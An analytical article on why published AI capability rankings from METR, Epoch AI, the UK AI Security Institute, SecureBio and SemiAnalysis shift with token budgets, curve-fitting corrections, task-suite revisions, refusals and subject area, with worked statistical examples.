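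Changing the token budget should seldom reverse the order of models from different generations, because the newer model usually starts ahead and also gains more from extra tokens. AISI's results in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* fit this. Seven models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no plateau. Each generation still beat its predecessor at the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Rival models of the same age start closer together, so a modest difference in how well they use extra tokens can reverse their order.

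AISI nevertheless caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what the best models can do. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

The cap also creates a difference between the two strongest models in that study. AISI's suite has six tasks of eight hours or more. Under the cap, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 did so on five. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth on every attempt. This one-task gap reflects a real difference in how many tokens the models need, but it disappears for a user willing to pay for more tokens.

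On the simulated corporate network, which AISI runs with up to 100 million tokens, the order of the same two models changed with the version tested. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI received finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 later did the same. A newer version finished it in six of ten. Chance could explain that lead, because two equally good models with nine successes between them in ten attempts each would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. The newer Mythos also finished a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence for it because no model had finished that attack before.

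The largest published effect of computing budget on a model's time horizon comes from Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit that applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity. Its founder, Peters, writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that ten professional security practitioners took part in the study used to set its task lengths. With a budget of two million tokens, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours and GPT-5.3 Codex had 3.1, according to the newsletter *Import AI 452*. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

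GPT-5.3 Codex's 10.5-hour time horizon at ten million tokens doesn't show that it is three times as good as Opus 4.6. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, explains that Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so the model got a second attempt as well as a bigger budget. Even with the same budget, a model that passes a task 30% of the time will pass it at least once in two attempts 51% of the time. The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since the longest task listed in the summary takes people 6.8 hours. Opus 4.6 would need the same reruns and budget before the two models could be ranked at ten million tokens, and the 0.1-hour gap at two million is too small to rank them.

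METR's software tasks seem less sensitive to the token budget. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond five million. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that the steady gains from larger budgets in cybersecurity may not hold for all software engineering. METR also routinely checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, because a limit can't change the ranking if no model comes close to it.

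Equal caps can also treat models unequally. METR raised the token cap for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because the interface it used to run the model made the scaffold use more tokens per action. It warns that this can make direct comparisons of token use between models misleading. Under a tight cap, a model run through an interface that uses more tokens would drop below models that were no more capable.

*Reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts, works like a computing budget that the evaluator sets separately for each model. Epoch's formula predicted horizons 18% to 32% longer than METR measured for o3 and three other OpenAI models. If METR's use of medium effort explains the whole gap, o3's horizon on the old suite would have been 111 to 124 minutes at high effort instead of 94, which would have moved it ahead of Grok 4 and perhaps ahead of Claude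 Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is the largest difference that effort could plausibly have made, because some of the gap probably reflects what OpenAI's models are good at. Higher effort probably wouldn't change GPT-5.2's rank, since it already led Opus 4.5 at METR's lower setting.

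## Published scores that changed when the method changed

When METR introduced its 1.1 suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of models it had already scored. The old and new estimates mostly use the same tasks, so comparing them shows how much a ranking depends on choices METR could reasonably have made differently. METR changed its estimates again in March, when it corrected an error in its curve fitting, and it introduced harder tasks in November. Epoch AI recalculates its whole index whenever it adds results, so its published scores change more often.

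### From 170 tasks to 228

METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, dropped 15 and added 73. It also edited 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the instructions, the human time or both. Most of the tasks it dropped or edited had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made cheating easy. Its announcement gives seven models a 50% horizon on both suites:

| Model | Old suite | Suite 1.1 | Change |
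|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |

All seven models kept their ranks, even though one GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half and GPT-5's rose by more than half. This was an easy test of whether the order would hold, because most of the models are far apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's old horizon was more than six times that of the better GPT-4, and no change in the table is nearly large enough to close a gap that size.

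The later version of GPT-4 led the March 2023 version by 57% on METR's old suite, but leads by only 3% on the new one. The 3% lead is not meaningful, partly because the March 2023 version was tested on METR's old software, before the model was withdrawn. METR writes that new estimates generally fall inside the old confidence intervals, but the later GPT-4's new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below its old interval, which started at 4.0 minutes.

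The announcement also left out the models most likely to swap places. METR had old time horizons for 33 models and rescored only 14. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a reworked scaffold, and some had been far from the frontier at release. The models without a new figure included Claude Sonnet 4.5 (122 minutes on the old suite), Claude Opus 4.1 (114), Grok 4 (109) and Claude Sonnet 4 (75), all of which sit close to o3 and Opus 4.

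METR later published 1.1 horizons for Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The encyclopedia entry *METR* lists them with the 14 models from January, so 16 models now have figures on both suites. Of the 120 possible pairs, three changed order. Opus 4.1 was ahead of o3 on the old suite, with a horizon of 114 minutes against 94, but is behind it on the new one, with 101 against 121. GPT-4 Turbo fell behind both Claude 3 Opus and the original GPT-4. Three more pairs are tied to the nearest minute, so Kendall's τ is between 0.90 and 0.95.

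Agreement is a little weaker for pairs of models released within six months of each other. Of those 43 pairs, two changed order and two are tied, which puts τ between 0.81 and 0.91. That is still high, but the two suites share 155 tasks. Suites that METR had built separately would probably agree less.

The seven 2025 models with both figures gained 19% on average, and a gain shared by all models doesn't change their order. Individual models departed from that average by a factor of about 1.2, so the ratio between two models' horizons typically shifted by a factor of about 1.3. Because o3 was only 9% ahead of Opus 4 on the old suite, shifts of that size gave the two a better than one in three chance of swapping places. They kept their order partly by luck.

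GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped places at 80% reliability when the task suite changed. On the old suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led by 32 minutes to 27, despite trailing badly at 50%. On suite 1.1, Opus 4.5 leads by 42 minutes to 41, which fits the view that the two were nearly tied at 80% all along. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon fell from 15 minutes to 10 while its 50% horizon rose slightly, another sign that the 80% figures depend heavily on the details of the task list.

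### The March correction

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software did not simply choose the horizon *h* and steepness β that made the observed passes and fails most probable. According to METR's note on modelling, it maximized

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term is a penalty on steep curves, a standard device called *regularization* that keeps a fit from chasing noise. Here it made every curve slightly too flat. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

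A flatter curve lengthens the horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones, because most of the tasks lie on different sides of their horizons. Suppose that the results pin the curve down at some typical task length t₀, where the logarithm of the model's odds of success is L. METR's formula then gives

h = t₀ × e^(L/β)

A strong model passes most tasks of typical length, so L is positive and a smaller β lengthens the horizon *h*. For a weak model, L is negative and a smaller β shortens *h*. If t₀ is one hour and β is 0.75, a model that passes 82% of one-hour tasks (L = 1.5) has a horizon of 7.4 hours, and one that passes 18% (L = −1.5) has a horizon of 8.1 minutes. If the penalty lowers β by 10%, the first horizon grows to 9.2 hours and the second shrinks to 6.5 minutes. A model that passes half of the one-hour tasks still has a horizon of one hour.

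METR's results follow this pattern, although the real curve is not fixed at exactly one point. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The penalty had also generally lowered 80% horizons, because most models' 80% point is at tasks shorter than the typical task.

An error that grows steadily with ability stretches the scores without changing their order. But the size of this error also depends on each model's slope, so models with close scores could still swap places. In February, METR had estimated GPT-5.2 at 6 hours 34 minutes and GPT-5.3-Codex at 6 hours 30 minutes. A correction that differed between them by more than 1% could reverse their order.

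The bigger danger is mixing figures from before and after the correction. The text of the *METR* entry gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, the February figure, but its table gives the corrected figure of 11 hours 59 minutes. The same table lists Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, METR's uncorrected January figure, so a ratio of the two models' horizons taken from that table would mix corrected and uncorrected figures.

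Mixing figures from before and after the correction can also produce a false order. METR added GPT-5.4 on 10 April, after the correction, with a horizon of 5 hours 42 minutes. That is shorter than the February figure for GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, even though METR ran GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning setting. But GPT-5.4 would overtake GPT-5.2 if the older model's figure fell by only 13%, and the correction lowered some recent models' figures by more than that. I would not treat the apparent decline as evidence that the newer model is worse.

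### Other curves through the same results

After removing the penalty, METR still had a logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. In its March note, METR tried about ten alternatives. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, because even people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Another uses a curve with much thicker tails, and a third uses the Weibull distribution from survival analysis, treating a failed task as a death. Some minimize squared error, so that a surprising failure on an easy task counts for less, and others drop the formula and average the success rates of tasks of similar length.

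For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 is the most sensitive because its horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks, where few tasks constrain the curve. METR also combined four of the curves with its correction for noise in the human task times. The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Every figure in the second column except the first is calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

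| Curve | Without noise correction | With noise correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, with the 0.995 ceiling | about 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | about 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull | about 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The shared slope gives the shortest horizon before the noise correction and the longest after it. The correction also shrinks the spread between the four methods, from a factor of about 1.4 to 1.15. The apparent disagreement about the right curve is therefore partly about how far to trust the lengths of the longest tasks.

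Opus 4.6 keeps its lead on the full suite under any of these curves. A 35% cut would leave its horizon at 7 hours 47 minutes, still ahead of GPT-5.2's even if that stayed at its published 6 hours 34 minutes. Using the shared slope and only the private tasks would lower Opus 4.6's horizon to about 5 hours 45 minutes. That is below GPT-5.2's published figure, but GPT-5.2's horizon would also change under the same method.

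The choice of curve could matter more further down the list, where Epoch's index and METR's horizons put Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in opposite orders. Opus 4.5's horizon would have to shrink by 26% to match Gemini 3 Pro's, which is 3 hours 57 minutes. A shared slope should shorten Opus 4.5's horizon because its curve is flatter. Gemini 3 Pro's horizon should hardly change because its curve already has close to the shared slope, with a 50% horizon about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, compared with 5.3 under the shared slope. I doubt that the shared slope alone would shorten Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 26%, but it would narrow the gap.

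### A curve with a flat stretch

METR's alternatives fitted flexible curves to one model at a time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a single flexible curve for all 26 AIs in their October 2026 reanalysis, so that each model's results help to determine its shape. Their simpler version is

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, β a slope that all the AIs share, and *f* a smooth function that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's shared-slope curve is the special case in which *f* is a straight line. The fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around *f*, and lets the difficulties of related tasks be correlated. It also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs. If runs were independent, METR's curve would predict that an AI's attempts at a task all end the same way about 60% of the time, but in the data they do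 83% of the time.

To compare the curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each curve on four groups and predicted the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both of their versions beat METR's shared slope on all 12. The shared slope beat METR's published method on 11. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

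The gain is concentrated there because those horizons fall between two and 30 minutes, where *f* is flat. An AI's 50% horizon is the time at which *f* equals α/β, so a small increase in ability lengthens the horizon a lot where *f* is flat.

Suppose difficulty rises by a quarter of a unit per doubling of task length between two and 30 minutes, and by one unit per doubling elsewhere. Two AIs whose abilities (α/β) differ by half a unit would then have time horizons two doublings apart within that range, a ratio of four, but only half a doubling apart outside it, a ratio of 1.4. The same difference in ability would therefore look much larger in that range on a chart of time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian give the example of an AI with a four-minute horizon and another with a 15-minute horizon, whose chances of success are about the same at every task length.

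As with METR's shared slope, the AI with the higher α has the longer horizon at every reliability level. The abilities should nearly always rank AIs in the same order as METR's published horizons. After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled them, the abilities matched the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996 among frontier AIs. With horizons that run from a few minutes to more than 16 hours, this implies a typical mismatch of about 12%. Models whose horizons differ by less than that, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, could swap places, but few others would. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may in effect show ability on a stretched scale more than it shows the length of task an AI can do.

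For the strongest AIs, both versions of Nguyen and Fithian's curve nearly coincide with METR's shared-slope curve. Their reanalysis is therefore most useful for interpreting the part of METR's chart between about GPT-4 and o1.

### Harder tasks in November

The tasks used in the original horizon calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Measured with the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on work with checkable answers.

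A 27-hour horizon on the new tasks and a 12-hour horizon on suite 1.1 come from different samples of work. January's change, which kept most of the tasks the same, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It moved individual 2025 models by a factor of about 1.2 above or below the gain they shared. A suite with a larger share of new tasks could move them further. A ranking that mixes scores from the two suites is unreliable unless the gap between models is large, and the only direct check is to compare the scores of models that METR has tested on both.

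The relationship between human time and AI difficulty may also change beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it need not be a straight line there, and that another flat stretch is quite possible. If there is one, small differences between the best models would again produce large differences in their horizons, and a few tasks would determine which of two models came out far ahead.

Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one of the November exercises that METR's horizon leaves out. A model could therefore improve on METR's chart without improving on tasks that need judgement, and a series that later included such tasks could rank models differently.

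### Epoch's index, recalculated

Adding a new benchmark can change the scores of old models. As a simplified example, suppose a model's results on four benchmarks would separately put it at 150, 152, 154 and 156 points, and the index takes roughly their average, 153. Epoch then adds a fifth benchmark, on which the model's result would put it at 143. Its average falls to 151, although its earlier results are unchanged. A rival with no result on the fifth benchmark keeps its score at first, and may now be ahead.

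The model's lower score also changes the estimated difficulty of the four older benchmarks, because its results on them are now attributed to a weaker model. That shifts the scores of every other model with results on those benchmarks. These shifts are small when a benchmark has results from many models and can be noticeable when it has only a few.

Epoch's scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a new estimate of the gap between them shifts the other models' scores together. If new results widened that gap by 5%, Epoch would have to compress the whole scale by the same factor. A model at 162.5 would drop to 161.9, and one at 152 to 151.9. The models' order would stay the same, but anyone who compared the new 161.9 with another model's older score could mistake the rescaling for a real change.

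Among the flagship models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro has lost one point on the index since December 2025, while Opus 4.5 has gained two and GPT-5.2 three, which put GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. All three later scores lie within the error bars that Epoch gave in December. The average change was a gain of a little over one point, and the individual changes varied around it by about two points. At the index's pace of about 14 points a year, two points represent less than two months of progress. A difference that small matters little when comparing models released a year apart, but it can change the order of models released in the same month.

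New flagship models' scores are probably the most likely to change, since these models start with few results and collect more over the following months. The leaders in September 2026 were closer together than the late-2025 rivals had been in December. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 161.1 on 1 September to 162 by the time GPT-6 Astra had joined the index, a change of about 0.9 points, compared with the 1.4 points between it and Fable 5. Hong's statement that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index describes the index as it stood when Epoch tested them.

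### Fixed question sets

A model's percentage on SecureBio's virology test depends only on its own answers to the 322 questions, so adding models or other tests cannot change it. An old score stays valid until SecureBio edits the questions, runs the model again or changes how it counts refusals. Changing how refusals are counted could reorder models without any new runs, since some models refuse far more questions than others. But SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index uses Epoch's method, so its old scores can change whenever SecureBio adds a metric.

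The UK's AI Security Institute has kept its token cap for measuring cybersecurity time horizons so that new results stay comparable with old ones. METR instead improved its task suite, even though this changed its earlier scores.

### What to record with a score

A citation of a METR horizon needs to include at least the suite, the reliability level and the publication date, which shows whether the figure predates 3 March 2026. For models that METR could have run in several ways, the reasoning setting and scaffold matter too. For example, METR has withdrawn its figure of about 14 hours for Opus 4.6, and the corrected 50% horizon on suite 1.1 is 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's results page displays suite 1.1 by default, where GPT-5 has a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, but its explanatory text still uses GPT-5's old-suite figure of around 2 hours 17 minutes.

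A score from Epoch's index needs its date and, almost as importantly, its interval. It is better to copy all the models' scores on the same day than to add a new model to an old list. A percentage from SecureBio's tests needs a note on how refusals were treated. A result from the UK institute needs the token budget and the exact version of the model, since a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack twice as often as the first.

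Readers often have to compare scores from two versions of a benchmark. They can convert one to the other using models that appear in both, but the estimate is imprecise. Grok 4 has a time horizon of 109 minutes on METR's old suite and no score on suite 1.1. If it gained the 19% that the 2025 models averaged, its horizon would be about 130 minutes, with a range of 108 to 156 given the usual variation. o3's 121 minutes on suite 1.1 falls within that range. Grok 4 led o3 by 109 minutes to 94 on the old suite, but comparing its old score with o3's new one would put o3 ahead.

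## Models that change places between subject areas

Changing the task suite or the curve can move one model past another even when both tests cover the same kind of work. Changing the subject can also reorder them, and the new order may be right, because one model may be better at mathematics and the other at programming. But models also swap places between subjects by chance, and a single swap isn't enough to tell whether the difference is real.

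The best way to find out why two models swap places is to check whether the swap recurs. If it came from luck in the choice of tasks, it should disappear on other tasks in the same subject. If it came from a quirk of one training run, it shouldn't recur in the company's next model. If the scaffold or the scoring caused it, it should disappear when another organization runs its own test.

A single index cannot represent a real reversal between two models. Epoch's formula, σ(α(C − D)), gives the model with the higher capability *C* the higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the benchmark's slope α and difficulty *D*. If two benchmarks put two models in opposite orders, the fit has to treat at least one result as error.

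A formula with several skills can represent a reversal. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model four abilities and lets each benchmark weight them differently. In simplified form:

expected score = g + (1 − g)·σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)

Here *g* is the score a guesser would get, and each *a* is the weight of one skill on that benchmark. Suppose model P has abilities of 2 and 1 on two skills, and model Q has 1 and 2. On a benchmark with weights of 1 and 0.2, P's total is 2.2 and Q's is 1.4. On a benchmark with weights of 0.2 and 1, P's total is 1.4 and Q's is 2.2.

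The four-skill version was much better than a one-skill version at predicting scores left out of the fit. But the fit included groups of people as well as AI models. People find visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, and many models show the opposite pattern, so part of the gain probably comes from separating people from models. The data are also thin, with about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs gave consistent definitions of the four skills only after the researchers added assumptions, including that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before. A new model's profile therefore depends partly on its predecessors' scores, so this method is a poor check on whether the model has kept its family's strengths.

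### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch's index in autumn 2026, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Lee compared the two models by subject and found that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

The reversal is real only if both gaps are real. If Epoch's software index is as precise as its general one, the probability that Fable 5.1 is really ahead in software is between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how strongly the two models' errors correlate. The probability that Astra is really ahead overall is between 0.77 and 0.85. If errors on the two indices are unrelated, the probability that both leads are real is about 0.66 to 0.80.

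It takes less evidence to show that the two models have different relative strengths:

relative strength = (software gap) − (general gap) = 3 − (−2) = 5 points

Both gaps are Fable 5.1's score minus the other model's. Under the same assumptions, the probability that this quantity is really above zero is 0.90 to 0.96. So the evidence that Fable 5.1 is better at software than its general score suggests is stronger than the evidence that the two models change places. The software index uses fewer benchmarks than the general one, so its real margin of error is probably wider than assumed here.

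Other organizations' results on software are mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra at its highest effort setting matched Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code and cost about 40% less per task. OpenAI describes Astra as state-of-the-art in software engineering in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A developer's own claim is weak evidence against Epoch's result, but Artificial Analysis has no stake in either model. Its finding of no gap is within the margin of Epoch's three-point gap.

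Astra's lead in mathematics is becoming harder to measure. OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which is too close to the maximum to show how much better Astra is than a rival with a similar score. The test will be even less useful for comparing later models.

The general ranking has since changed again. By 23 October, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with 169 points, and Fable 5.1 had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Because first place changed hands in about two months, a subject profile that lasts over several releases would be more useful to a buyer than the overall lead.

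### Claude's strengths from one generation to the next

Epoch AI found such a profile in late 2025, when it looked for patterns in benchmark scores beyond general capability. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The first component weighted all the benchmarks positively and captured about half the variation. The second gave large positive weights to tests in which a model works through a task on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). Its largest negative weights were for the video test VideoMME (−0.35), the visual puzzle test VPCT (−0.28), and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26).

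The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all Claude models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. Epoch called the component "Claudiness". It was barely larger than a component from random data of the same shape, and Epoch had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models. If a company's models resemble each other on the tests they were run on, filling in gaps this way makes them look even more alike.

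A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026), supports part of the pattern. Most generations of Claude, including the most recent, scored higher on the software index than on the general one. If each new model were equally likely to land above or below its general score, five in a row would land above it one time in 32. The real chance is higher, because successive models take many of the same benchmarks and a peculiarity of one test would favor all of them.

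METR measured longer horizons for several 2025 Claude models than Epoch's formula predicted. This is separate evidence because METR uses its own tasks and scaffolds. Together with Fable 5.1's software score, it makes Claude's relative strength in software the best-supported trait of any model family in these series. Because this strength is relative to other companies' models, it would shrink if rivals improved faster at software, even if Claude models also improved.

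Earlier Claude models scored clearly lower in mathematics than overall, but the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. Astra's record shows that OpenAI still leads in mathematics, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is weaker at mathematics than its general level would suggest.

The third part of the pattern, Claude's strength at operating a computer, may have disappeared. OpenAI claims that Astra leads in computer use, and reports scores on the newer OSWorld 2.0 of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, with 69%. A company can train for tasks that its earlier models did badly, so its models' strengths can change from one release to the next.

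### One benchmark with eleven subjects

The research firm SemiAnalysis released its own benchmark of professional work in November 2026. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes how 14 specialist companies helped to write 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. The tasks are so hard that Opus 5.5 led the first ranking with 12%.

The leading model differed by field. Opus 5.5 won in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. GPT-6 Astra won in materials science and AI self-improvement tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon won in biology and narrowly in software engineering, where a Claude model would be expected to win based on Epoch's index.

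The 206 tasks cover 11 fields, so the average field has about 19. A model that scores 12% in a field of that size has passed about two tasks, and passing one more would raise its score by about five points. Narrow wins like Gemini 4 Carbon's in software could come from a single task. Kan and colleagues noticed that models from one family sometimes have very similar patterns of high and low scores across fields. That is better evidence of real strengths than any one win, because chance would not give two models the same pattern, although models from one family may also refuse the same tasks.

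Later in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) added the newest models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%. They describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering despite its overall lead. Epoch found the same pattern in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, using different tasks. The reversal between Astra's general rank and its software rank has passed more checks than any other in this section.

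The overall gap of 2.9 points is about six tasks. If each model attempted every task once, a paired test of passes and fails would find that gap statistically significant by the usual standard only if the models' results differed on eight tasks or fewer. They probably differed on more, because both models scored low and their strengths are so different. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is therefore uncertain, even though Kan and colleagues are confident that their ranking is right.

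Refusals also affect this benchmark, because Anthropic and OpenAI use safety classifiers, programs that block some requests about cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues published a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit for incomplete answers. OpenAI's model came first in both rankings.

### Biology

The unreleased model in SecureBio's comparison was a test version of GPT-5.5, which SecureBio examined for a week in April 2026. It scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the highest SecureBio had measured, and outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. GPT-5.5's results on SecureBio's other three knowledge tests were:

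| Test | GPT-5.5 | Models ahead when refused questions don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half of the test |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%), which each refused about 16% |

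Epoch's index puts GPT-5.5 well ahead of Opus 4. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on 1 September, and Opus 4's score in the paper behind the index converts to about 141 on the public scale. That gap of about 18 points represents well over a year of progress, so Opus 4's lead on two biology tests would be a remarkable strength if it were real. But on the pathogen test, the lead is based on fewer than a tenth of the questions, and those may well be the easier ones.

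World Class Bio is a fairer comparison because refusals were less common, but the order still depends on how SecureBio treats them. If refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 would score about 48% and GPT-5.2 about 47%, both below GPT-5.5, which refused only 5% of questions. GPT-5.2 Pro would score about 53%, roughly level with GPT-5.5.

The size of the margins also depends on what they cover. SecureBio gives World Class Bio scores of 53.2% plus or minus 0.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 56.2% plus or minus 0.8 for GPT-5.2. Margins this narrow can cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. World Class Bio has 96 questions. If two models give different results on a fifth of them, a gap has to exceed about nine points to be likely to hold on a new set of similar questions. GPT-5.2's lead of three points is well short of that. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead of ten is just over it,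 but its refusals and its run-to-run margin of 3.8 points make that result uncertain too.

Other models led on ABC-Bench, SecureBio's agent test, which has three tasks on assembling DNA. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly in every run on planning the DNA pieces, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on writing code for a laboratory robot. All the models did worse on the third task, which has no published method.

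GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but led none of them. Reviewers found strong biological reasoning but also simple coding mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a script. That combination could plausibly explain why a model ranks first on knowledge and lower on agent tasks, and it fits the software weakness of later OpenAI models in Epoch's index. But the evidence is thin, because the top scores on two of the three tasks are perfect and so can't show how far the leaders are ahead, and GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of its attempts at the third.

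In the GDPx results, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in biology and Gemini 4 Neon second. Kan and colleagues think this is mainly because Google's models refuse less.

### Cybersecurity

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of each other in spring 2026. AISI's suite of self-contained tasks hardly distinguished them because both passed all the longest tasks once AISI lifted its token limit. No task in the suite takes a person more than 12 hours, and AISI explains that success rates near 100% provide almost no upper bound on either model's time horizon.

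On the simulated networks, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first attack twice as often as GPT-5.5 and was the only model to finish the second. If GPT-5.5 also made ten attempts on the second network, two equally good models would produce both results by chance about 7% of the time. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the first network's result alone, but it doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold.

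Epoch's cybersecurity index gives the same order, with 165 points for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5, though the three-point gap is within the index's margin of error. Mythos Preview is level or ahead on Epoch's index and both kinds of AISI test, which makes it a little more likely that it is the better model. The evaluators therefore agree on cybersecurity, and the order doesn't reverse. By October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index with 171, but Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

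In 2025, a software engineer working alone got a more surprising order by applying METR's method to five cybersecurity benchmarks with 552 tasks. OpenAI's small model o4-mini came out slightly ahead of two larger models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a time horizon of about six minutes. The logs showed no sign of a grading fault, and the engineer attributed the result to noise. Each model attempted each task only once, and few tasks took people longer than ten minutes. The project also limited models to between 15 and 25 tool calls on the harder tasks, which may favor a model that works in fewer steps. This swap is best treated as chance unless the same order appears in repeat runs or a second evaluation.

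Safeguards can reverse the order in this subject too. Kan and colleagues found that Muse Wonder Full was the best available model on the GDPx cybersecurity tasks by a meaningful margin, because rivals' classifiers blocked some of the work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can find ways to exploit software flaws. Both results can be right, because the GDPx result ranks models as customers can use them, while ExploitBench measures what a model can do when it attempts the tasks.

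### Chinese and American models

The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed ones depends on the subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April).

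GLM-5.3 scores within a few points of both, so its estimated lag is rough. The best score on the cybersecurity index rose by 14 points in the roughly six months between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a four-point error in GLM-5.3's score would change its estimated lag by almost two months.

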